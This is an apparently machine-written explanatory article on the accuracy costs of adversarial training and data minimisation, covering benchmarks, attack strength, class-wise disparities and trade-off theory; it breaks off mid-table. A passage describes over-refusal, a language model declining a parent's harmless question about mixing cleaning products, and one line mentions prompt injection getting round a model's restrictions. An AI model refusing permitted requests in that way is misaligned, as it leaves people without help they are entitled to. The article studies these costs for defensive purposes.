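# Performance costs of adversarial training and data minimisation in machine-learning models

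## What adversarial training and data minimisation do, and what they can cost

Adversarial training prepares a machine-learning model for inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. Data minimisation limits the personal data used to build and run a model to what is necessary for its purpose. The two measures protect against different attacks, and an organisation can adopt either without the other. Both can make a model worse at its ordinary task, because they depart from the usual way of making a model accurate, which is to gather as much data as possible and train on it unaltered. The loss varies widely and is sometimes close to zero.

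### Training, test data and accuracy

A machine-learning model is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters, so developers don't write rules for telling a cat from a lorry. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* describes developers preparing examples, choosing the model's architecture and then adjusting the parameters to make the expected loss small. The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. It is low when a photograph of a cat is labelled "cat" and high when it is labelled "lorry".

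A model can score well on its training examples just by fitting their details, so developers hold some examples back as test data. Accuracy is the share of these test examples that the finished model gets right, and clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that no attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is a fair guide to performance only while the inputs in use resemble those in training. A model trained on images from a hospital's old scanner may do worse on images from a new one, and the difference between the images is an example of distribution shift.

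### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, cites pictures of turtles that a model classifies as guns, and a stop sign with stickers on it that an image model fails to recognise, though any person would. Slightly distorting a photo of a face can also make a facial-recognition system match it to someone else. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls these evasion attacks, and its *Machine learning principles* puts them in the same category as prompt injection, in which an attacker uses specially written text to get round a language model's restrictions.

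Whether a model withstands an attack depends on how much the attacker may change the input. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A digital photograph typically stores each pixel as three channels (red, green and blue), each with a value from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every channel by up to eight levels, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Most people would struggle to see the difference. Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated budget. The figure means very little without the budget, and it covers only one sort of change. Stickers on a stop sign alter a few pixels by far more than eight levels, so a model with high robust accuracy at 8/255 may still fail on them.

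Researchers usually write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, and D is the source of the examples. The model f has parameters θ, and L is the loss. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of that change in the channel where it is largest. Adversarial training chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss, given that an attacker first alters every input, within the budget, to make the loss as large as possible.

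The inner step, the maximum inside the brackets, is the attack. Finding the exact worst change for a large network would take too much computation, so the training program approximates it. It works out which way to move each channel to raise the loss, moves it slightly, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this a few times. The outer step then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the altered picture its correct label. The old attacks fit the adjusted model less well, so the program generates new ones throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set of altered pictures.

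A numerical ε is hard to apply to language models because text has no pixel channels and an attacker on a chatbot can rewrite the whole request. Language-model developers tend to report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make a model do something it should not.

### Data minimisation

The best-known statement of the data minimisation principle is Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" in relation to the purposes of the processing. UK law has the same wording. The principle also limits how little data an organisation can use, since data insufficient for its purpose would probably not be adequate. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) stresses that the principle does not ban the processing of personal data. An organisation has to identify the minimum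 its purpose requires and process no more than that, and the minimum depends on the case.

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of research on data minimisation, gives a definition that engineers can apply. It counts any change to the data as minimisation if it leaves less information for an adversary who gains access at some point in the system. GDPR's definition of personal data includes IP addresses, cookies and records of online behaviour, so deleting names and social security numbers is not enough.

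Horizontal minimisation means using fewer records, for instance the files of 5,000 patients instead of 50,000. This lowers the risk across a population, but anyone whose record stays in the set is as exposed as before. Vertical minimisation means using fewer or coarser attributes in each record, such as by leaving out a patient's occupation, storing an age band instead of an exact age, or adding random noise to a measurement. Staab and colleagues also have a category for transformations whose output no person can read, such as turning a patient's file into a compact list of numbers.

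The same work describes a pipeline in which clients supply data, a collector gathers it, and a server trains and later runs the model. In the running example, the clients are patients, the collector is a hospital that wants to predict a disease, and the server belongs to a cloud provider. Each party can reduce the data, and it matters which one does.

| Where the reduction happens | What it could look like | Who still handles the fuller data |
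|---|---|---|
| With the patient | Withholding an answer, adding noise to a reading | Nobody but the patient |
| At the hospital, before it passes data on | Dropping or merging measurements, removing names | The hospital |
| In the hospital's storage | Keeping only a reduced copy for later use | Whoever had access before storage |
| At the cloud provider, during training | Limiting the effect of any one record on the model | The hospital and the provider |

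Reducing the data early in the chain often protects against everyone further along, while reducing it at the end relies on every earlier party being trustworthy. The pipeline runs once for training and again for inference, when the finished model makes a prediction about a new patient. Minimising the training set does not protect that patient if the hospital still asks for thirty measurements and sends all of them to the cloud.

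Data minimisation is a security measure as well as a matter of privacy, because attackers cannot steal records that nobody holds or extract details that never went into a model. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a given record was in the training data. The ICO gives the example of a model that predicts when patients will leave hospital: an attacker who establishes that a particular person was in the training data learns that this person visited one of the hospitals. Model inversion can reveal more. In an early demonstration, an attacker who already had some demographic facts about patients could infer their genetic markers from a model that predicted anticoagulant doses. The NCSC therefore advises that properly sanitising or anonymising sensitive training data could reduce the impact of such an attack, and perhaps make an attacker less likely to try.

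Data minimisation does not fully protect privacy. Staab and colleagues point out that the number of attributes an organisation has dropped is a naive measure of privacy, because attributes correlate and an attacker may be able to infer the missing ones from those that remain. Information can also leak when raw data stays on people's own devices, as in federated learning. The collector receives only updates to the model, but a curious collector can still recover whole training examples from a user's update.

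Removing records can increase the privacy risk for the people whose records remain. The ICO names overfitting, where a model fits particular training examples too closely, as one possible cause of vulnerability to privacy attacks. Overfitting can result from too many attributes or too few examples. Vertical minimisation counters it by removing attributes, but horizontal minimisation may cause it by removing examples. An organisation that wants a guarantee about individual records needs a method such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can change the trained model.

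### The kinds of cost

The natural baseline for measuring a performance loss is the undefended counterpart, a model as similar as possible to the protected one but trained without the protective measure. The accuracy gap is the protected model's clean accuracy minus that of its undefended counterpart, so a negative gap is a loss. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a phone app for naming garden plants correctly identifies 94 of 100 ordinary photographs without adversarial training and 89 with it. The gap is −5 percentage points, and gardeners get the wrong name more often even when nobody is attacking the app.

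Data minimisation, at least, does not always lower clean accuracy. Staab and colleagues note that careful minimisation can often improve a model's performance and save computing and storage during development. This is plausible where the discarded data was mostly noise. They also hold that privacy and usefulness are fundamentally at odds in the limit, which is hard to dispute because removing enough data leaves nothing to predict from. In practice, an organisation has to work out how much it can remove before accuracy falls. Critics doubt that developers of large language models, which rely on huge collections of text, can minimise personal data and stay competitive.

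In language models, the loss may appear as over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rather than as lower accuracy. For example, a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, in order to store them safely, and the model declines because the question resembles one about making poison gas. The same model could still answer exam questions as well as before, so a developer who checks only those would miss the problem.

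Most of the extra computing in adversarial training comes from its inner step, where each small move of the attack takes roughly as much computing as an ordinary training step. If a firm retrains its spam filter in an hour, adding seven such moves per step would stretch that to about eight hours. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with NCSC and other agencies, warns that the computing required may also limit the use of privacy-preserving techniques. Some of these techniques need more data as well, which is a problem for an organisation trying to hold less. Differential privacy, for example, requires a larger training set to reach a given level of accuracy.

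Average accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group. Publishers of sensitive tables often suppress small counts, because a rare combination of age and postcode can identify one person. Staab and colleagues observe that this removes records for being rare, even though they may not be sensitive, and that it can disproportionately harm under-represented groups. If 2 per cent of a hospital's patients come from a small community, and accuracy for them drops from 90 to 70 per cent while everyone else's stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, and most readers would conclude from that figure that the measure did almost no harm.

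Adversarial training and data minimisation can also reduce adaptability, a problem that tends to appear later. A gym that stores its members' ages only in ten-year bands cannot then train a model that needs exact ages unless it asks everyone again. A protected model may also respond less well than an undefended one to fine-tuning (further training on a new task) or to a distribution shift.

### What official guidance advises

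UK guidance treats the two measures rather differently. Data minimisation is a legal duty wherever an AI system processes personal data, and the ICO is explicit that this duty still applies when a system needs a lot of data. In its view, some minimisation techniques require no compromise, while others need to be balanced against aims such as statistical accuracy and non-discrimination. It expects organisations to consider the relevant techniques from the design phase, and when they buy a system. These organisations therefore have to decide how to minimise and how far. Evidence about accuracy can help them judge what data their purpose requires, but a drop in accuracy does not exempt them from the principle.

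Adversarial training is more optional. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) suggests requiring it where nobody controls the inputs and a failure of the model's integrity would be catastrophic. This fairly narrow recommendation is probably sensible, since a model that sorts a company's own scanned invoices faces few attackers. The guide also describes adversarial training as security-specific data augmentation (making extra training examples by altering existing ones) and presents it as an addition to what developers already do. This description understates the computation required, because the min-max version has to generate new attacks throughout training.

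NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other partners, advises developers to weigh the value of adversarial training and privacy-enhancing techniques alongside the model's complexity, how easily they can interpret it, and whether they can adapt it to their needs. They should also revisit their choice as research and threats change. NSA identifies a specific trade-off between protecting training data from membership inference and maintaining accuracy on the task.

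NCSC acknowledged in 2022 that many defences from academic research may be imperfect or untested outside academia. This seems not to have changed much since. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, a more recent NCSC paper still finds that the dedicated mitigations for weaknesses specific to machine learning are often neither mature nor widely deployed. An organisation that estimates the performance loss from a laboratory benchmark should therefore expect to measure it again on its own system.

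## How to measure the cost

Papers on adversarial training often report the accuracy of the defended model but not that of its undefended counterpart. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the example of a paper that reports 84 per cent clean accuracy for an adversarially trained model. Unless the paper also reports an undefended model's accuracy on the same task, readers can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10, a difference that could decide whether a company adopts it.

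### Setting up the comparison

The task and the attack should be fixed before measuring, because changing either one changes the result. Fixing the attack means deciding how much the attacker may alter an input, how to measure the alteration, and what the attacker knows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that fixes these choices for defended image classifiers. The leaderboard uses three standard collections of photographs: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and ships), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand classes). The attacker knows everything about the model and may change each colour channel of each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range on the CIFAR collections and 4/255 on ImageNet.

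An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any channel. CIFAR-10 also has a leaderboard with an ℓ2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 0.5, on a scale where each channel runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads this evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture can change each channel by only about 2.3 levels out of 255, but could instead concentrate it on a few pixels.

Measurements of the cost of data minimisation should use a fixed privacy attack, such as membership inference. A language model's test data should also include harmless requests that the model might refuse.

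The next step is to train or find an undefended model with the same architecture, data and computing. Extra training images raise both clean and robust accuracy, which is why Croce and colleagues mark the entries that used them. If only the defended model had extra images, the comparison will understate how much the defence reduced clean accuracy. Computing is harder to equalise. Adversarial training uses several times as much computing per step, so two models that have seen the same images the same number of times have not had equal computing. It is probably best to state whether the comparison holds constant the computing or the number of times each model sees the images.

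Each model also needs its own tuning. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, note that studies of differential privacy commonly reuse settings that worked for the ordinary model, which puts the private one at a disadvantage. On their smaller datasets, they tried 128 combinations of settings for ordinary training and 384 for private training, which has one more setting to choose. They chose the best combinations by cross-validation (holding out each fifth of the training data in turn) and kept a separate test set for the final result.

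The cost of data minimisation is the difference in performance between a model trained on the full data and one trained on the reduced data. Both models should be tested on complete data. If a hospital deletes the records of patients over 90, who are easy to identify, and then tests its model only on the remaining patients, any loss of accuracy for the oldest patients will not show up in the results.

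Two runs of the same training program usually give slightly different models, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Researchers should therefore train both models with several random seeds (the numbers that fix these random choices) and compare the gap between the models with the spread between runs. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks, with four seeds. For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 62.82 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.016. This small spread suggests that the attack gives consistent results, but they attacked the same trained model each time, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

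The size of the test set also affects how precisely the cost can be measured. If a model gets 94 per cent of 10,000 pictures right, chance in the choice of pictures gives that figure a margin of error of about half a point either way. The robustness tests in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) use 1,024 examples, which gives a margin of about three points when accuracy is near 50 per cent. Testing both models on the same pictures reduces the uncertainty about the difference in their accuracy. Software can also shift a result slightly. Croce and colleagues found that clean accuracy on ImageNet changed by up to 0.16 points between versions of the same programming library.

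The final report should give clean and robust accuracy for both models, with the spread across seeds, and break the figures down by class and by group of people.

### VanillaBench

Few published defences come with a counterpart trained in this way. In a July 2026 benchmark, Bunzel tried to supply the missing comparisons afterwards. He took all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed on four tracks (combinations of dataset and budget) and subtracted the accuracy of various undefended models from each one's clean accuracy.

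Most of these reference figures come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. For each dataset, Bunzel used the best entry, the median entry and the median of the top ten, both with and without models trained on extra data. He also used the best entry available by the year each defended model appeared, and the accuracy of an undefended model with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives mean values, with gaps in percentage points.

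| Track | Defended models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best undefended | Gap to median undefended | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

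The mean gap to the best undefended model runs from −7.7 to −29.5 points, and the mean gap to an undefended model with a matched architecture runs from −3.5 to −17.5. The first gap shows how far a defended model is from the state of the art. It overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers performance, because it includes the effect of an older or weaker architecture. The matched gap is the better estimate of that effect. Allowing for the year of publication changes almost nothing, because the best undefended models appeared early and kept their lead.

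The mean clean accuracy of defended ImageNet models rose from 62.56 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.35 per cent for those published in 2024. But the ten most robust models still trail the best undefended one by an average of 13.06 percentage points on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100.

The accuracy loss from a defence can look large or small depending on which undefended model is the reference. The most robust model on the main CIFAR-10 track, a very large WideResNet, has a clean accuracy of 93.6 per cent. That is 5.9 points below the best undefended model, at 99.5 per cent, but only 1.74 points below the 95.34 per cent that Bunzel lists for WideResNet-40-8, a smaller network in the same family. The 1.74-point gap probably understates the loss, since the very large network might score higher than WideResNet-40-8 if it were undefended. Another WideResNet, the 28-10, reaches 96 per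 cent.

On the ℓ2 track, the choice of baseline can determine whether a defended model shows a gain or a loss. Croce and colleagues noted that their best model there scored 95.74 per cent on clean images, nearly a point above their undefended model's 94.78. Against the 99.5 per cent reference, the same score is a loss of 3.76 points.

VanillaBench is a preprint, and Bunzel took the undefended accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of training the models himself. About half of the architecture matches (94 of 184) are approximate. With only the exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from −17.47 to −13.96, though that figure is based on just ten models, and the two CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly. The training data may also differ between matched models, since about a quarter of the defended models on the CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks used extra data. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose undefended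 models trained with the original recipes. Newer versions with improved recipes would have widened the gap.

The filter for extra data also looks doubtful. On every track, the best entry without extra data has exactly the same accuracy as the best entry overall, which would be surprising if extra data helps as much as people think. Bunzel himself warns that the site's labels may be imperfect. The leaderboard's entries end in 2024, so the benchmark can't show whether newer defences reduce performance less. Some figure captions also contradict the tables, which are consistent with one another and are the better source. One caption puts every defended model on the main CIFAR-10 track at or below 64 per cent clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49 per cent.

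### When the defence pays for itself

Bunzel deliberately doesn't merge clean and robust accuracy into one score, because the trade-off has two dimensions. Someone who has to choose a model can still combine them by asking how often attacks come. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. If c is clean accuracy and r is robust accuracy, with the subscripts d for defended and u for undefended, the defended model is right more often when

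$$(1-p)\,c_d + p\,r_d > (1-p)\,c_u + p\,r_u$$

and solving for p gives the break-even share:

$$p^* = \frac{c_u - c_d}{(c_u - c_d) + (r_d - r_u)}$$

The top of the fraction is what the defence costs on an ordinary input. The bottom adds what it gains on an attacked one.

The defended CIFAR-10 model from the leaderboard scores 93.6 per cent on clean inputs and 75.28 under attack. Compared with an undefended model that scores 99.5 and 0, it loses 5.9 points on clean inputs and gains 75.28 under attack. The break-even share is therefore 5.9/81.18, so the defended model is more accurate overall once more than about 7.3 per cent of inputs are adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the best undefended model scores 91.0 per cent on clean inputs, and the most robust defended model scores 78.80 on clean inputs and 62.12 under attack. If the undefended model again scores 0 under attack, the break-even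 share rises to 12.2/74.32, or about 16.4 per cent.

Both results depend on which model the defended one is compared with. The break-even point for CIFAR-10 falls to 2.3 per cent if the alternative is the model that scores 95.34 per cent. For ImageNet, it falls to 5.8 per cent if a firm would otherwise use a model of median accuracy (82.6 per cent).

The 0 per cent is an assumption about these undefended models, but a reasonable one, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues tested scored 0.00 per cent even on the ℓ2 track, where the budget is weaker. The calculation also assumes an attacker who knows the model fully and stays within the budget. A less informed attacker would fool the undefended model less often, so the defence would gain less and the break-even point would probably be higher.

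The assumption that every mistake does equal harm is perhaps the least realistic. A mislabelled holiday picture annoys a photo app's user, while a forged document that passes an identity check could be expensive. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the CIFAR-10 break-even share drops from 7.3 to about 0.8 per cent. Few organisations know what share of their inputs is adversarial, but many could say whether it is probably nearer one in ten or one in a million. At one in a million, the defence is not worthwhile by either calculation unless a successful attack does enormous damage.

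### Why weak attacks flatter a defence

The 75.28 per cent in the CIFAR-10 calculation was measured with a particular set of attacks. These may miss the worst permitted change to a picture, so the figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, which makes the break-even share look lower than it is.

Attacks can fail for reasons that have little to do with a model's robustness. The usual attack takes fixed-size steps along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and can get stuck if the step size is badly chosen. When a model is extremely confident in its answers, the gradient may also be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*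 (2020) by dividing a CIFAR-10 model's raw scores by a constant, which changed none of its answers but made the same attack far more effective.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each new defence. The first two follow the gradient and adjust their step size automatically, and one of them uses a loss that isn't affected by rescaling the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest change that will alter the model's answer. The fourth tries random changes and checks the model's scores, without using gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Using different attacks matters because accuracy can vary greatly between them: one defended model kept an accuracy of 89.48 per cent under one of the first two attacks and 0.00 per cent under the other.

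Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, testing defences with a random component separately. All but one scored lower than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of them. The exception was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that needed much more computation.

Weak attacks had also made the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy look smaller than it was. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the seven with the highest clean accuracy all lost at least 15 points of claimed robust accuracy, so a defence that seems to lose almost no clean accuracy deserves a particularly hard test. One of the seven had a clean accuracy of 92.82 per cent and a published robust accuracy of 66.9 per cent, which AutoAttack cut to 26.93. Compared with an undefended model with 99.5 per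 cent clean accuracy, its break-even share rises from about 9 per cent to about 20 per cent.

Even AutoAttack can be too weak. It measured one model's robust accuracy at 18.50 per cent, against a published 52.4, and Croce and colleagues then reduced this to 7.40 by running the random attack 30 times instead of once. AutoAttack now gives a warning when the random attack beats the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points, because this suggests that something is blocking the gradients. The leaderboard also excludes defences that a standard test can't judge reliably, such as models that behave randomly or have no usable gradients. Researchers need to test those with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence.

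Croce and Hein meant AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it is still commonly used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it, while noting that researchers often measure robustness improperly. The paper repeats an older checklist, under which researchers should use adaptive attacks, use a diverse set of attacks, and check that each attack has run until it stops improving. A model that passes all of these tests may still be unsafe in use, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge, because real attackers need not keep to the budget used in the tests.

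### Losses that an average hides

Adversarial training affects some classes more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, at 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so rarity can't explain the differences they found. Without adversarial training, every class had a robust accuracy of 0. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies, and the break-even share for each class, calculated with the formula above.

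| Class | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Robust accuracy, defended | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 58% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 33% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 5% |

Over all ten classes, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 8.5 points, and the break-even share of altered pictures was about 16 per cent. For cats, clean accuracy fell by 23.5 points and protection improved little, so adversarial training would improve accuracy on cat pictures only if an attacker had altered more than half of them.

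Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial training hurts classes that were already hard. In a simplified example with one compact, easy class and one widely spread, hard class, they prove that it moves the boundary towards the hard class, which raises accuracy on clean inputs for the easy class and lowers it for the hard one. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found performance gaps between classes across many datasets and architectures, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. They attribute the gaps partly to classes that look alike. When they gave the weaker classes more weight in training, overall accuracy or robustness fell.

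Researchers have since proposed many remedies. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists methods that give each class its own weight or attack settings, and one that trains directly for the worst class. The problem persists in leaderboard models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 17 CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ2 track and found that cats were the least robust class in 76 per cent of them. They measured robustness as a lower bound on the change to an image needed to alter the model's answer, averaged within each class.

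It is less clear whether the problem gets worse as models become more robust. Shah and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst class tends to grow, whereas Croce and colleagues had found that the disparity shrinks. The two teams measured both robustness and disparity differently. Croce and colleagues divided the spread between classes by the average. Suppose one model has robust accuracies of 20 and 40 per cent on two classes, and a better model has 40 and 64. The gap grows from 20 to 24 points but shrinks relative to the average. Someone worried about the weakest class would do best to look at its accuracy directly, which doubles in this example.

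Differential privacy can produce a similar pattern, though group size matters more there. The usual training method limits how much each example can change the parameters, then adds random noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested its effect on handwritten digits after cutting the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Compared with ordinary training, differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99 to 98 per cent on the 2s and from 97 to 77 per cent on the 8s. Examples from a rare class tend to push for larger changes because the model hasn't learned them yet, so the limit removes more of their influence. With so few examples, the noise easily outweighs what remains.

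The same paper reports larger losses for darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier, and for African-American English in a classifier that labels tweets as positive or negative. Both experiments are harder to interpret than the one on digits. The darker-skinned faces came from a different collection of photographs, and a test set of 5,000 images in the stated proportions would contain only about 83 of them, so a difference of several points could be due to chance. In the tweet experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made the task easier by adding emojis to about 90 per cent of the tweets. The choice of emoji depended on the tweet's correct label and dialect.

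According to a review by Demelius and colleagues, most later studies confirmed that the losses can be uneven across groups, and some found this even when the groups were balanced. In 2023, de Oliveira and others suggested that the extra harm to some groups comes mainly from reusing settings tuned for ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues checked this on six datasets and found that separate tuning often helps but doesn't reliably remove the disparity. Tuning on private data also leaks some information about that data.

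Uneven losses are not inevitable, however. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) used differential privacy to fine-tune models already trained on other data. Their medical image classifiers showed no larger disparities between demographic groups than non-private ones. Some differentially private training methods adjust the limit on each example's influence as training goes on. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that setting a minimum for this limit improved accuracy for the worst-off class.

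Results can also depend on how a study measures performance. On a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, Demelius and colleagues found that differential privacy widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An organisation that will act on yes-or-no predictions should therefore compare groups on the errors in those predictions, and choose that measure before seeing the results.

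## Why adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

Researchers have disagreed since about 2018 over whether adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs because of the task itself or because of how models are currently trained. If the task itself is the cause, no amount of data or engineering will remove the loss. Otherwise, an organisation might be able to reduce it, for instance by collecting more images. The question remains open partly because the mathematical examples on each side describe different situations.

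### Weak clues that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The classifier sees one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small and positive, so its sign matches y slightly more often than not.

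Suppose that p is 0.95 and there are 100 weak features with η = 0.3. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 62 per cent of the time. Their average is far more reliable because most of the noise cancels out. Its mean is 0.3 in the direction of the right class and its standard deviation is 0.1, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean towards the wrong class. A classifier that relies on the average is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one that relies on the strong feature, so ordinary training favours the average.

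An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can shift each weak feature by the full amount towards the wrong class, which moves the mean from 0.3 to −0.3. The averaging classifier is then right about 0.1 per cent of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't change its sign.

| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
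| Average of the 100 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

In this task, adversarial training moves the model from the top row to the bottom one, at a cost of about 4.9 points of clean accuracy. A cleverer mixture of the features can't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the attacker's budget ε is at least 2η, its robust accuracy is at most

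$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent clean accuracy, the bound is 95 per cent, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

When an attacker reverses the weak features of a +1 example, the result usually looks just like an ordinary −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Attacked examples that create this confusion make up 95 per cent of all attacked examples, whereas the ordinary examples they resemble make up only 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Each point of clean accuracy that the classifier gains on those ordinary examples therefore lowers its robust accuracy by 19 points, because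 95 is 19 times 5.

More data wouldn't remove the trade-off, because it comes from the task itself. But the trade-off depends on the strong feature being imperfect and on the attacker's budget being large enough to reverse the weak features. If the attacker could shift each feature by only 0.1, the averaging classifier would still be right 97.7 per cent of the time under attack, so there would be little reason to give it up.

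To see whether real data behaves like this, Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the answer, and adversarial training dropped them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they restricted it to the pixels most closely related to the answer. As they included more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This supports their explanation fairly directly, though a linear classifier for two digits is much simpler than a large network for photographs.

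### Errors near the decision boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. If a model gets an attacked input wrong, either it was already wrong about the original or the original lay so close to the boundary that the attacker could push it across. The robust error is therefore the sum of the ordinary error (which they call natural error) and the boundary error:

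$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The most robust model on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a natural error of 6.4 per cent and a robust error of 24.72 per cent, so its boundary error is 18.32 per cent.

The identity alone doesn't imply a trade-off, because both terms could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which they can't both be zero. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct class alternates in strips of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten strips. A classifier that follows the strips makes no ordinary errors, but every input is within 0.1 of an edge, so an attacker can make it fail every time. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

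The example has limited relevance to photographs, because an attacker who moves an input into the next strip changes the correct answer as well as the classifier's. Changing each channel of a cat photograph by 8/255 doesn't change its correct label.

The more lasting contribution is a training method, TRADES, that lets a developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

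The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second measures how far an attacker can shift the model's output by altering the picture, and reducing it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. This second term doesn't use the correct label y, so a developer can also calculate it on unlabelled pictures. The min-max form of adversarial training instead compares the output for the altered picture with the label, and has no separate term for ordinary accuracy.

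The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the relative importance of the two terms. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. If β is extremely large, the model does best by giving nearly the same output for every input, like the constant classifier in the strips example. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255.

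| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

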